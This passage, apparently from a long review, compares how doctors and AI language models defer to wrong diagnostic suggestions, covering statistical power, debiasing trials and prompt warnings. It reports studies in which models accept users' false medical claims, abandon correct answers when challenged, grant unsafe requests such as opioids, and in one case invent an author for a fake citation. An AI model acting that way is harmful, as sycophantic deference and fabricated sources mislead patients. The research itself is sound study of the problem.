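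None of these experiments tested the most capable models available in late 2026 with reasoning switched on. Manoranjan and colleagues turned reasoning off even for the free-tier models. It is hard to guess what difference reasoning would have made, because when Joy and Farhan compared four models with more and less reasoning, more reasoning delayed the first unsafe agreement in three and made it come sooner in the fourth. The published rates are best read as showing that the fault exists and can be measured, and anyone who plans to use a newer model will have to measure it again.

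### How many answers a test needs

An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. To compare the share of right answers in two groups, p₁ and p₂, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The pooled estimate for doctors' reasoning tools, on its generous conversion, is a rise from 50% to 59%. Detecting that takes 7.85 × 0.492 / 0.0081, or about 480 answers in each group.

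Few trials with doctors come close. The 29 experiments behind the pooled estimate averaged 94 participants, usually divided between two or more groups. An experiment with 78 independent answers per group, the number Staal and colleagues had for each version of their letters, would detect a rise from 50% to 59% about one time in five. It would reach 80% power only for a rise to about 71%. Staal and colleagues planned for an effect of roughly that size, which psychologists conventionally call medium, and gained some precision by comparing each intern with himself or herself. A trial of this size that finds no effect rules out a large one, but could easily have missed a small one.

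A trial also needs more answers when each doctor gives several. A doctor who is good at one case tends to be good at the next, so eight answers from one doctor carry less information than one answer from each of eight doctors. If each doctor gives m answers and ρ is the correlation between them, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With eight cases per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.1, each group needs 816 answers instead of 480, which takes 102 doctors.

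When testing models, the number of distinct cases is a tighter limit than the number of trials. Ping and colleagues ran 1.2 million trials, but all of them came from 500 medical questions, each used 2,400 times under different conditions. Their results also varied more between questions than between models. When the user challenged an answer, the odds of deference were about 16 times as high for a question that readily produced it as for an average question, and 5.6 times as high for a highly deferential model as for an average model. Repeating the same question another thousand times therefore reveals little about how a model will handle new questions, and a test built from easy cases can make any model look resistant to deference.

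Manoranjan and colleagues' main significance tests treated every conversation as independent, which overstated the precision of the results. They therefore repeated the comparison between levels of belief by resampling whole cases from their 1,391. All the differences remained, with margins of error under two points.

Another advantage of models is that a tester can give them exactly the same cases before and after a fix. The comparison then depends only on the cases where the answer changes between right and wrong. If a fix corrects 14% of the answers and makes another 5% wrong, accuracy might rise from 50% to 59%. About 180 cases are enough to detect that improvement, compared with 480 in each group if the tester used different cases before and after.

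Changes in discrimination are harder to detect, because d′ combines the sampling errors of two rates. Suppose a remedy moved the residents from accepting 80% of right suggestions and 41% of wrong ones to accepting 84% and 35%, which would raise d′ by 0.3. Detecting that change between separate groups would take roughly 650 right suggestions and 650 wrong ones in each group. With eight cases per doctor, that means more than 300 doctors in all, even if every answer were independent. A model could be tested on that many suggestions in an afternoon, provided someone has collected enough cases with a verified diagnosis and a plausible wrong one to suggest.

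## Missing knowledge or misplaced trust

A test can show that a wrong suggestion changes a diagnosis without showing why, and the right remedy depends on the reason. *Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes a 55-year-old man who came to a walk-in clinic near closing time, complaining of constipation. He also had lower back pain and tingling in his legs, and he thought a laxative would help. The doctor examined him briefly and prescribed a strong one. That night he could not urinate. An emergency physician suspected cauda equina syndrome, a compression of the nerves at the base of the spine that can cause permanent loss of bladder control. A scan confirmed it, and surgeons operated immediately.

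Croskerry and colleagues blame bias. They think the doctor adopted the patient's idea of the problem and stopped searching too soon, but they admit that no one can tell from a case description how a doctor was thinking. Perhaps this doctor knew that back pain and tingling legs can signal a spinal emergency, but failed to think of it because of the talk of constipation. Or perhaps the doctor had never learned this, and would have prescribed the same laxative to a patient who offered no opinion. A course on resisting suggestions could help in the first case, but in the second the doctor would need to learn about spinal emergencies.

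Developers of a diagnostic model also have to choose between teaching it more medicine and training it to resist suggestions. If the model can't recognize the signs of cauda equina syndrome, training it to resist suggestions will only make it keep giving its own wrong diagnosis. If it can recognize the signs but disregards them once a patient mentions constipation, training it on more medical text is unlikely to help much.

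### The dispute over doctors

Croskerry and others argue that biased reasoning, mostly fast and intuitive, causes many diagnostic errors, and that doctors can learn to catch it. Their list of biases includes deference, usually under the name of framing. Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, define framing to include the influence of an earlier doctor's analysis. In 2013 Croskerry and colleagues still called the evidence for bias in medical diagnosis scarce and relied partly on research from other fields.

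Much of the medical evidence comes from reviews of cases that went wrong. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) analysed 100 errors and found cognitive factors in 74% of them. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon, and the most common single cause was premature closure, in which a clinician stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis.

Diagnostic errors accounted for 20% of more than 23,000 malpractice cases in Massachusetts, according to Royce and colleagues, and 73% of those errors involved an identifiable lapse in reasoning. Only 3% of cases involved a lack of knowledge. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the 3% is a share of all the cases, not of diagnostic errors alone. If every case in that 3% was a diagnostic error, lack of knowledge would account for 15% of diagnostic errors.

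Experiments give better support to the bias explanation. Royce and colleagues cite one by Krupat and co-workers, who gave senior physicians, residents and medical students four cases in which contradictory information appeared halfway through. The senior physicians were no more accurate than the students and tended to stay with their first impression. If only knowledge mattered, the senior physicians should have done better, though the experiment used only four cases.

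In *Why do doctors make mistakes?* (2014), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues tested 72 residents on 12 cases, half of them complex. Some cases included details that strongly suggested a particular disease but had nothing to do with the patient's actual problem. Residents correctly diagnosed 43% of the complex cases without these details, 36% with the details at the end, and 18% with the details at the beginning. Every resident diagnosed cases in all three formats, so a difference in knowledge between groups cannot explain the drop of 25 percentage points. But the effect depended on how complex the case was, which suggests that secure knowledge gives some protection.

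The main opponent of this view is Geoff Norman of McMaster University, who co-wrote some of LeBlanc's studies of suggestion. In 2017 Norman and five co-authors argued that the evidence does not support blaming most errors on bias, that gaps in knowledge contribute substantially, and that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce their errors. Mamede co-wrote both that paper and Croskerry's, so the two camps overlap. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger version of the argument, attributing errors to a lack of access to the right knowledge rather than to faulty processing.

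*Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) reviews several experiments in which slowing down did not prevent errors, as it should have if hasty intuition caused most of them. In one, residents and senior doctors saw ECGs and chest X-rays for between 0.175 and 1 second and judged whether they were normal. They were right roughly 70% to 83% of the time, and longer viewing helped only a little. In another, with viewing times from 1 to 20 seconds, longer viewing slightly raised the rate of correct alarms but also raised the rate of false alarms. In signal detection terms, the extra time mostly shifted the threshold for calling an image abnormal and did little to improve discrimination.

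Doctors who know more also seem to have healthier patients. *Association between primary care physician diagnostic knowledge and death, hospitalisation and emergency department visits* (Gray, Vandergrift and McCoy, 2021) compared internists' answers to the diagnostic questions on a certification exam with their patients' outcomes. According to the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which sets the exam and has an interest in the result, high scorers' patients had a 35% lower risk of death and a 31% lower risk of hospitalisation for one of 13 commonly misdiagnosed conditions. The study was observational, so high scorers may differ from other doctors in other ways. The diagnostic questions also test reasoning, so the scores don't measure knowledge alone.

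Royce and colleagues reply that the experiments on slowing down were too weak to be conclusive. In a trial by Norman's group, residents told to be thorough spent only about 20 seconds longer per case than those told to be quick. A timer ran on the screen, and nobody taught the residents how to reflect. One of the cases was a textbook carbon monoxide poisoning, so further thought would not change the diagnosis. Royce and colleagues also argue that medical students benefit little from debiasing because they have too little medical knowledge to draw on.

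That argument still leaves a large role for knowledge. Royce and colleagues describe another experiment in which an instruction to reflect helped stronger residents on questions of any difficulty but helped weaker residents only on the easier ones. Reflection apparently helps people use what they already know. Knowledge can also protect against bias. In a later trial, residents who knew the features that separate look-alike diseases were less easily misled.

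Part of the disagreement is about labels. According to Royce and colleagues, the doctors in malpractice cases that reviewers attributed to a lack of knowledge were familiar with the disease but did not consider it. Norman's group would call that a failure to access knowledge, and Croskerry's would call it premature closure. A more useful question for choosing a remedy against deference is whether the doctor would have thought of the disease if nobody had suggested another one.

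### Looking for bias after the fact

Reviewers have often tried to answer that question by reading case records. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested how well this works. They recruited 37 physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis, who could be expected to know the common biases. Each physician read eight accounts of how a doctor had worked up a case and chose from a list the biases they thought were present. The outcome implied that the doctor's diagnosis was right in half the accounts and wrong in the other half.

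The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They agreed on which biases were present little more than chance would predict. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it ranged from 0.000 to 0.044 for individual biases. In *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, a review of the study, Sherbino reports that the physicians found a diagnostic error in 8% of their judgements when the outcome fitted the diagnosis and in 60% when it did not.

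The studies that attribute most errors to bias depend on this kind of judgement in hindsight, so a figure such as 74% is weak evidence of how often bias was the cause. Hindsight could distort judgements about knowledge in the same way, so the finding that inadequate knowledge was uncommon is also uncertain.

Zwaan and colleagues did not show that the doctors in these accounts were unbiased. Two reviewers may agree that a doctor stopped looking too soon, but one may call it anchoring and the other premature closure. The study was small, and according to the review Sherbino posted, the definitions of the biases are unclear and the cases may have lacked detail. Still, anyone who asks an expert, or another AI model, to read a failed conversation and name the cause should expect similar trouble.

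### Asking a model twice

A tester can directly check how a model would have answered without the suggestion by giving the model the same case in separate conversations, with and without the suggestion, and comparing the answers.

Suppose two models each diagnose the same 200 cases, first alone and then with a plausible wrong suggestion. The counts are invented.

| Without the suggestion | With the wrong suggestion | Model A | Model B | Likely explanation |
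|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 104 | 106 | The model knew the answer and kept it |
| Right | Wrong | 36 | 10 | Misplaced trust |
| Wrong | Wrong | 54 | 80 | Missing knowledge |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 4 | Mostly chance |

Both models get 110 cases right with the suggestion, so they would score the same on a test that always included one. Without it, Model A gets 140 right and Model B gets 116. Removing deference could raise Model A's accuracy from 55% to about 70%, but it would raise Model B's only to 58%, so Model B needs more medical knowledge first.

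A wrong suggestion is unlikely to lead a model to the right diagnosis, so Model A's 6 cases in the last row probably arose because models can answer the same prompt differently each time. If so, about 6 of the 36 apparent cases of misplaced trust in the second row may also be due to chance. Running each version several times and taking the most common answer reduces this noise. It also helps to check whether the model's wrong diagnosis was the suggested one. If it wasn't, the suggestion may have changed the model's answer without the model accepting it.

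Researchers cannot fill in such a table for doctors because they have to show the two versions to different people, so they get only the totals. If one group got 140 of 200 cases right without the suggestion and a similar group got 110 right with it, the suggestion could have spoiled anywhere from 30 to 90 diagnoses, depending on how many it corrected.

The third row is the hardest to interpret. A model may be wrong both times because the case is ambiguous, or because it failed to use knowledge it has, as some models did with accounts in a patient's own words. A tester can investigate by adding the relevant fact to the prompt, such as that the pain of a twisted ovary often starts suddenly and comes in waves. If the model then gets the case right without the suggestion, it probably lacked that fact or did not think of it. This row can also include cases of deference. A model that switches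 from its own wrong diagnosis to the suggested one is wrong both times, but it has deferred as much as one that abandons a right answer.

Repeating the test with correct suggestions shows how much benefit a remedy might remove. Suppose that they lead Model A to the right answer in 42 of the 60 cases it got wrong alone, but that it now misses 4 of the 140 it got right. It then gets 178 right, a net gain of 38. Wrong suggestions produce a net loss of 30, so on average Model A does better with suggestions than without them whenever more than 44% of them are right (30 divided by 68). Making it ignore every suggestion would recover the 30 cases but lose the 38.

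### ChatGPT and the residents' cases

In an early comparison of this kind, *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave ChatGPT, using GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, the cases from five published experiments designed to mislead doctors. The experiments had tested a total of 265 residents in internal and family medicine, comparing cases that contained or followed something misleading with cases that did not.

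In three of the experiments, the misleading material was part of the case. The 2014 experiment by Mamede and colleagues used distracting details. For example, a patient with stomach cancer was also a smoker who had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and whose father had had a stomach ulcer, all of which point towards an ulcer. The other two described the patient as either neutral or difficult, for instance aggressive or distrustful. On average, the misleading material reduced the residents' accuracy by 12 percentage points, GPT-4's by 21 and GPT-3.5's by 9.

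The average for GPT-4 combines two rather different effects:

| Misleading material | Residents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting details at the beginning | 54% → 39% | 58% → 25% |
| Distracting details at the end | 54% → 44% | 58% → 34% |
| Difficult patient, first experiment | 64% → 54% | 67% → 50% |
| Difficult patient, second experiment | 51% → 41% | 63% → 50% |

None of the differences between GPT-4 and the residents was statistically significant, so GPT-4's larger drop does not show that it was more easily misled. With 12 cases, 58% and 25% are about seven and three correct answers. Some shift towards diagnosing an ulcer was also reasonable, since painkillers do cause ulcers. The results for the difficult patients are a clearer sign of a fault, because the patients' behaviour did not suggest a particular disease. Schmidt and colleagues think that ChatGPT may have treated the behaviour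 as a symptom.

The remaining two experiments tested availability bias. In one, residents first judged a diagnosis for two cases and then diagnosed eight others, some of which looked similar but had a different cause. In the other, they first assessed a Wikipedia article about a disease. This reduced the residents' accuracy by 15 points on average. GPT-4 received the same tasks in the same order, and its accuracy stayed at 75% in the first experiment and 50% in the second. It gave the same diagnoses even after Schmidt and colleagues told it to keep the earlier cases in mind.

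GPT-4 therefore went wrong when the misleading material was part of the patient's story, but not when it came from an earlier case. A referral letter or a patient's own theory is part of the story, so these results suggest that a model would defer to them even if it showed no availability bias. They also suggest that remedies aimed at a doctor's memory of recent patients have little to correct in a model, at least within a single conversation.

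Both models are now old, and Schmidt and colleagues asked them for diagnoses without explanations. Newer models still defer to suggestions. But on the exam cases used by Manoranjan and colleagues, with reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna both made more than three times as many mistakes without pressure from the patient as that pressure added. The increase is a net figure, so we can't tell from it how many correct diagnoses became wrong under pressure. The counts in the four-row table would give that number and help explain why MedGemma lost less accuracy than Gemma.

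### What makes a model give way

Another way to rule out missing knowledge is to supply the right answer. In half of the trials in their August 2026 study, Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the instructions that a model receives before the conversation begins. They also varied the evidence that the user offered for a false claim: none, a citation of a nonexistent article, or an appeal to an expert consensus in made-up guidelines. The table gives the share of trials in which the models accepted the false claim.

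| | Claim in the first question | Claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verified answer not supplied | 3.73% | 7.80% |
| Verified answer supplied | 1.34% | 6.30% |
| User offers no evidence | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| User cites one fake article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| User cites a fake consensus | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Supplying the verified answer cut acceptance by 64% when the claim came with the question, but by only 19% when the user challenged a correct answer. The second figure probably understates the benefit, because Ping and colleagues counted only conversations in which the model's first answer was right, and supplying the answer presumably added harder questions to that count. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, they found that the odds of giving way to a challenge were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer. Even so, the models often abandoned an answer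 they had just given that was still in their context, which missing knowledge cannot explain. Looking up medical facts before answering will therefore remove only part of the problem.

How much the models deferred to different users is also hard to justify by expertise. The odds that a model would abandon a correct answer when challenged were 2.19 times as high for a medical student as for a layperson, but only 1.23 times as high for a nurse. A student's challenge had almost as much effect as a physician's. If the models were weighing the reliability of the source, we would not expect a student to have so much more influence than a nurse.

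On average, fake evidence made the five models more likely to accept a claim that came with the question and less likely to accept one that came as a challenge. But one model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave way to challenges more often when users cited a fake article (12.6% of trials) than when they offered no evidence (7.9%).

Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation by analyzing 235,765 samples of written reasoning from two models, all from trials that supplied the verified answer. In trials with fake sources, the models devoted 24.1% of their reasoning sentences to assessing the user and the evidence when the claim came as a challenge, compared with 18.2% when it came with the question. In one pair of trials, a supposed nurse cited the same kind of fake source on a question about taste disorders. When the nurse challenged its answer, Qwen3-235B flagged the citation as implausible and kept the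 answer. When the citation came with the question, it accepted the citation and invented an author and a study method for it. A model that has already dealt with the medical question may be able to devote more of its reasoning to the claim.

After a challenge, models in these samples gave way in fewer than 2% of trials when they wrote little about their earlier answer, and in about 77% when more than 40% of their reasoning was about it. It is unclear which causes which, since a model that is about to give way may write about its supposed mistake for that reason. Written reasoning also does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Still, telling a model to reconsider the findings seems safer than telling it to reconsider its previous answer, and a tester can compare the two instructions.

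The subject of the question also mattered. Models accepted false claims in 16.6% of trials about how common a disease is or who is at risk, and in 13.7% even when given the verified answer. For questions about symptoms and diagnosis, the overall rate was 5.5%. These were consumer health questions with a single verified answer, and answering them is simpler than diagnosing a patient. The rates may also differ for the models behind commercial chatbots.

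Some of a model's deference may come from how developers train its tone. Ping and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who has changed a diagnostic model's tone therefore has reason to repeat the test with and without suggestions, even if the model's medical training has not changed.

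## Teaching about bias and warning against it

The simplest remedy for a bias is to warn about it. Medical schools warn students in lectures and seminars, and developers can add a sentence or two to a model's prompt. Neither adds much medical knowledge, so both should help mainly where the doctor or model already has enough knowledge to reach the right diagnosis.

### A seminar for medical students

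Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, ran the first controlled trial of this kind of teaching in medical students. They gave final-year students at McMaster University a 90-minute seminar on availability bias and search satisficing, which means ending the search after finding one diagnosis and so missing a second.

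The seminar followed Croskerry's recommendations. Groups of about 15 students worked through cases with an instructor, practised checking their own reasoning for the two biases, and then learned the correct diagnoses. Control students had the same 90 minutes for private study.

More than three weeks later, all the students took a computer-based exam that included six test cases. Two cases had two correct diagnoses, such as a heart attack and an irregular heart rhythm on the same ECG. Two had only one correct diagnosis, to identify students who had learned to search too much. In the other two, the correct diagnosis was uncommon and easy to mistake for a common one, as when a lung abscess looks like pneumonia.

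| | Trained students (145) | Controls (46) |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Reported a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 20 percentage points. If each student counts as one observation, the true difference in the first row could be from −13 to +21 points. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit, but not one of nine points, the generous estimate for reasoning tools in general.

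Both groups reported a second diagnosis in cases that had none more often than they looked for one in cases that had one. This suggests that the students could not tell which cases called for a longer search, and the seminar did not teach them how. The cases differed, however, so the comparison is only a rough measure of that ability.

Sherbino and colleagues did not randomise the students. The first eight groups to pass through the emergency department received the seminar, and the next three served as controls, until a curriculum change ended recruitment. The two groups came largely from different class years and may have differed in ability. In the two cases with a single diagnosis, 76.5% of the trained students identified it, compared with 55% of the controls. If the controls were weaker to begin with, this difference makes the seminar look more effective than it was.

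The researchers offer several explanations for the result. Novices may already reason slowly and analytically, which would leave little hasty intuition to correct. Having to monitor their own reasoning at the same time may overload their working memory. The cases may also have been too simple for further analysis to help. The researchers doubt this, because in one of their earlier studies quicker diagnoses were more accurate in both simple and complex cases. They also question whether fast thinking causes most errors, as one of them, Geoff Norman, has done in other work. They suggest that experienced doctors might benefit more than students.

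### Knowing about bias and making fewer errors

Another trial had a much better result. Jenkins and Youngstrom (2016), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Debiasing Improves Assessment and Treatment Selection*, recruited 137 mental health professionals for online training on bipolar disorder in children, which clinicians often miss and often diagnose in error. Everyone watched a short overview of the disorder, and 56 people, chosen at random, also received less than half an hour of training in common biases and how to counter them. All then judged four written cases. The group trained in biases made an average of 1.5 errors, compared with 3.0 in the other group.

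Some of the differences were large. In the case of a depressed 14-year-old girl, clinicians were supposed to ask about past episodes of mania. Of the trained group, 23% made an error on this case, compared with 69% of the others. In the case of a boy with both bipolar disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the error rates were 29% for the trained group and 59% for the others.

However, besides teaching awareness of bias, the training included a mnemonic for the symptoms most specific to bipolar disorder, symptom checklists, and a method for calculating the probability of the disorder. One of the four cases tested that method directly. About 6% of children at an outpatient clinic have bipolar disorder, which is odds of 0.064. The boy in this case had an affected relative, which multiplies the odds by 2.5, and a questionnaire score that multiplies them by 2.3. The result is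 odds of 0.37, or a probability of 27%. The trained clinicians' average estimate was 34% and the others' was 46%. Clinicians who had just learned the calculation had an advantage on this case whether or not they watched themselves for bias.

Jenkins and Youngstrom also wrote the cases to match the errors they had taught, and they tested participants only immediately after the training. The trial is good evidence that clinicians can quickly learn to avoid specific mistakes with a specific disorder. It is much weaker evidence that general awareness of bias reduces errors, and it did not test deference to someone else's diagnosis.

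Most courses that report success measured something other than errors. Hartigan and colleagues describe a long-running curriculum that improved residents' knowledge and recognition of biases, but its organisers did not check whether the residents made fewer mistakes with patients. Emergency physicians who attended a workshop rated themselves better at spotting and countering bias. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) reports on a 30-minute lecture to 14 first-year residents. Ginsburg did not measure their diagnoses, but the share who said they had good or extensive knowledge of biases rose from 36% to 86%, and all 14 expected to change how they worked.

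Smith and Slack ran a workshop that taught family medicine residents about cognitive error. Trained supervisors then helped the residents apply the ideas to their own patients. According to Hartigan and colleagues, the residents did not get better at recognising when they were at risk of bias.

People who use AI show a similar gap between awareness and behaviour. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and co-workers in which warning labels for sycophantic AI changed what people thought of the AI but not how much it influenced them.

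### Why awareness does not carry over

Doctors cannot easily notice a bias while it is affecting them. Even the experts in the study by Zwaan and colleagues, who could read the whole story, could not agree on which biases were present.

Doctors also can't tell from a general warning which cases it applies to. A surgeon who knows that referral letters can mislead still needs medical evidence, such as the sudden onset of the pain, to decide whether a particular letter does. Without it, the surgeon can only become warier of all letters, which raises the threshold for accepting them but does not make it easier to distinguish misleading letters from accurate ones.

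Finally, people forget, so a single session may have little effect weeks later, when the doctor is busy with a patient. But forgetting is probably not the whole explanation. Sherbino and colleagues had earlier run a small pilot, without an adequate control group, in which the seminar had no effect even when students took the test immediately.

It matters even less for a model, because a developer can include the same warning in every prompt. The other two obstacles may remain. A model may not detect that a suggestion has affected its reading of a case, and a warning that suggestions can be wrong does not show whether a particular one is. The experience with doctors therefore predicts that warnings alone will help models only a little, and unevenly.

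Warnings might work better on models than on doctors. If a model agrees with users because its training rewarded agreement, the error comes partly from how it interprets its task, which an instruction can change. A model that can identify ovarian torsion but answers "appendicitis" to match the user's view might stop doing so when the developer instructs it to disagree. Doctors who defer usually aren't withholding a different diagnosis, so they have less to gain from such an instruction.

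### Warnings that name the bias

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, tested warnings on six models that are now old. They took 1,273 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams and added a sentence that pointed to a wrong answer. They wrote seven versions of this sentence, each for a different bias. Two versions were suggestions in the sense used here. In one, a patient was convinced of the wrong answer, and in the other, most colleagues believed it.

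The researchers then added a warning for each bias. The warning about patients' beliefs included the sentence "Patients' internet research can be misleading and should not replace professional medical assessment." In the warning about colleagues' beliefs, they recommended openness to several perspectives and pointed out that a widely held belief can be wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after each warning.

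| Model | No suggestion | Patient's wrong belief | Colleagues' wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 69.8% → 72.8% | 62.5% → 68.7% |
| Mixtral | 51.8% | 46.0% → 50.3% | 42.8% → 49.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 28.8% → 44.8% | 23.9% → 29.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 42.9% | 32.2% → 43.5% | 21.3% → 30.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.7% | 16.9% → 31.9% | 13.9% → 18.1% |
| PMC-Llama | 33.4% | 19.7% → 21.6% | 15.5% → 17.1% |

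When the bias came from the patient's belief, warnings helped more than the small benefit that clinician trials predict. In five of the six models, the warning restored about three quarters or more of the lost accuracy. GPT-3.5 gained 16 percentage points, more than any plausible estimate of how much reasoning tools help doctors.

The warning about colleagues reversed most of the loss in GPT-4 and Mixtral, but only about a fifth in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. One possible reason is that the warning about patients named a source to distrust, while the warning about colleagues gave general advice. The models may also have given colleagues more weight than patients.

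With a warning, accuracy rose in 35 of the 42 combinations of seven biases and six models, stayed the same in two and fell in five. All five falls were for warnings about cultural background or about confirming one's first idea. A warning can therefore also do harm, though most of these falls were small.

Two features of the experiment make the warnings look better than they would be in practice. Schmidgall and colleagues knew which bias each question contained and chose a matching warning, so the model did not have to work out which warning applied. The suggestion was also always wrong, so a model could have scored well by rejecting every suggestion.

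The second problem is worse for another method they tried, putting worked examples in the prompt. After one example of a model wrongly accepting the colleagues' answer, GPT-4's accuracy on those questions rose from 62.5% to 73.7%. Adding a second example, in which the model resisted a wrong suggestion, raised it to 74.5%. GPT-4 may have learned to weigh the evidence better, or just that the answer attributed to colleagues is wrong. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 42.8% without examples to 37.2% with one and 37.8% with both.

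### Instructions not to give in

Newer experiments have tested whether an instruction still works when a user argues with the model. In the *MedPRESS* experiment on unsafe beliefs, Joy and Farhan ran each of their 600 conversations with and without an explicit instruction not to be sycophantic. Averaged over 20 models, the instruction reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% of answers. Safe answers replaced about two thirds of the eliminated unsafe answers, and vague answers replaced the rest. With the instruction, 77.8% of conversations still contained at least one unsafe answer, down from 92.9%.

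The instruction therefore often delayed agreement without preventing it. In one conversation about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), GPT-OSS-120B had the instruction in its prompt and gave safe answers for three turns. It gave way once the patient cited outside evidence and demanded agreement. The instruction was still in the model's context but no longer had enough effect, so the practical result was similar to a student forgetting a seminar.

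Joy and Farhan also compared four models with less and more reasoning. The next table shows how many answers each model gave before its first unsafe one, averaged over the three kinds of scenario. The maximum is five, for a model that never agreed.

| Model | Less reasoning, no instruction | Less reasoning, with instruction | More reasoning, no instruction | More reasoning, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
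| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The same kind of instruction made almost no difference to Phi-4-Mini. With the instruction, GPT-OSS-20B held out about a quarter of a turn longer when it reasoned little. When it reasoned more, it held out nearly a full turn longer, which was most of the conversation. A developer who tests a warning with reasoning switched off may underestimate its effect. Both models are small, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

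In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as doctors in simulated emergency consultations, where patients demanded opioids for back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. The prompt gave the models something more specific than a warning, the relevant clinical guideline, which advised against the request. The patients kept pressing for ten exchanges.

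The models gave in to 36% of the patients. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini each refused all 75 requests, while Mistral Medium 3.1 granted all 75. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52% of requests for scans. Success rates varied much more between models than between the patients' tactics. Fear, anecdotes, persistence, confident assertion and supposed scientific studies each succeeded in 35% to 39% of consultations.

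Peng and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on prompts alone to keep clinical models safe. The results support this for many of the models, but they do not show how much the guideline helped, because no model was tested without it. The prompt also gave conflicting instructions, telling the model to consider guidelines but also to be empathetic, and describing patient satisfaction as important. A prompt that simply prohibited unnecessary scans might have worked better.

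A model that refuses unnecessary treatment does not necessarily keep its diagnoses when users challenge them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up most of its diagnoses when challenged, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept nearly all of its own. Yet Gemini gave in to 36% of the patients in the emergency consultations. A written guideline may have helped Claude hold its position in those consultations, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks and settings.

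The licensing-exam questions, the emergency consultations, and the conversations that Joy and Farhan used contained only wrong beliefs or unjustified requests, so they cannot show whether an instruction also makes a model reject good suggestions.

### Getting a model to notice the influence

An instruction to disregard something works only if the model can identify it and set it aside. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that stigmatising language about patients in clinical notes skewed models' decisions. Asking the models to rewrite each note in neutral terms before deciding helped less than asking for step-by-step reasoning, and neither method helped much. The models had trouble identifying the language that influenced them, just as doctors have trouble noticing their own biases.

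A suggested diagnosis should be easier to find than a disparaging tone, because someone usually states it outright, but a model can find it and still be influenced by it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) summarises an experiment by Lou and Sun in which GPT-4 and Gemini made numerical estimates after seeing another number. Telling the models to ignore that number did not fully remove its influence. The same paper cites a survey of six cognitive biases in which prompts that made models aware of a bias worked well, so whether a warning works probably depends on the bias.

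*CogBias* (2026) shows how much the effect of debiasing instructions can depend on the bias. The instructions raised average accuracy across three models from 17.7% to 24.3% on problems whose wording invites a mistake, but lowered it from 57.9% to 44.6% on problems about the halo effect, in which one good quality colours the judgement of others. The researchers suspect that such instructions can interfere with shortcuts that were giving correct answers. None of the problems involved diagnosis, but relying on a referral letter is also a shortcut that often gives the right answer.

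Asking a model to state an influence openly may work better than telling the model to ignore it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), researchers showed models a number and had them restate it before giving their own estimate. This reduced the number's average influence on all five test items, whereas giving the models more room to reason had not. The reduction was modest, and the number's influence on one model, DeepSeek-V3, increased. The test also had very few items, and all five would move in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

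A similar prompt for a diagnostic model might ask it to record who suggested each diagnosis and on what evidence before it weighs the findings. Unlike a warning, this gives the model a specific step to carry out. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found in *Debias It Yourself* that specific steps for revising an answer reduced social stereotyping in models more than training on examples alone.

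## Requiring alternative diagnoses

A cognitive forcing strategy gives the doctor or model a specific task, whereas a warning leaves them to work out what to do about a doubtful suggestion. The most common task is to name other diagnoses and look for evidence supporting them. The idea came from psychology, where researchers had already tried it on other kinds of judgement.

### Considering the opposite

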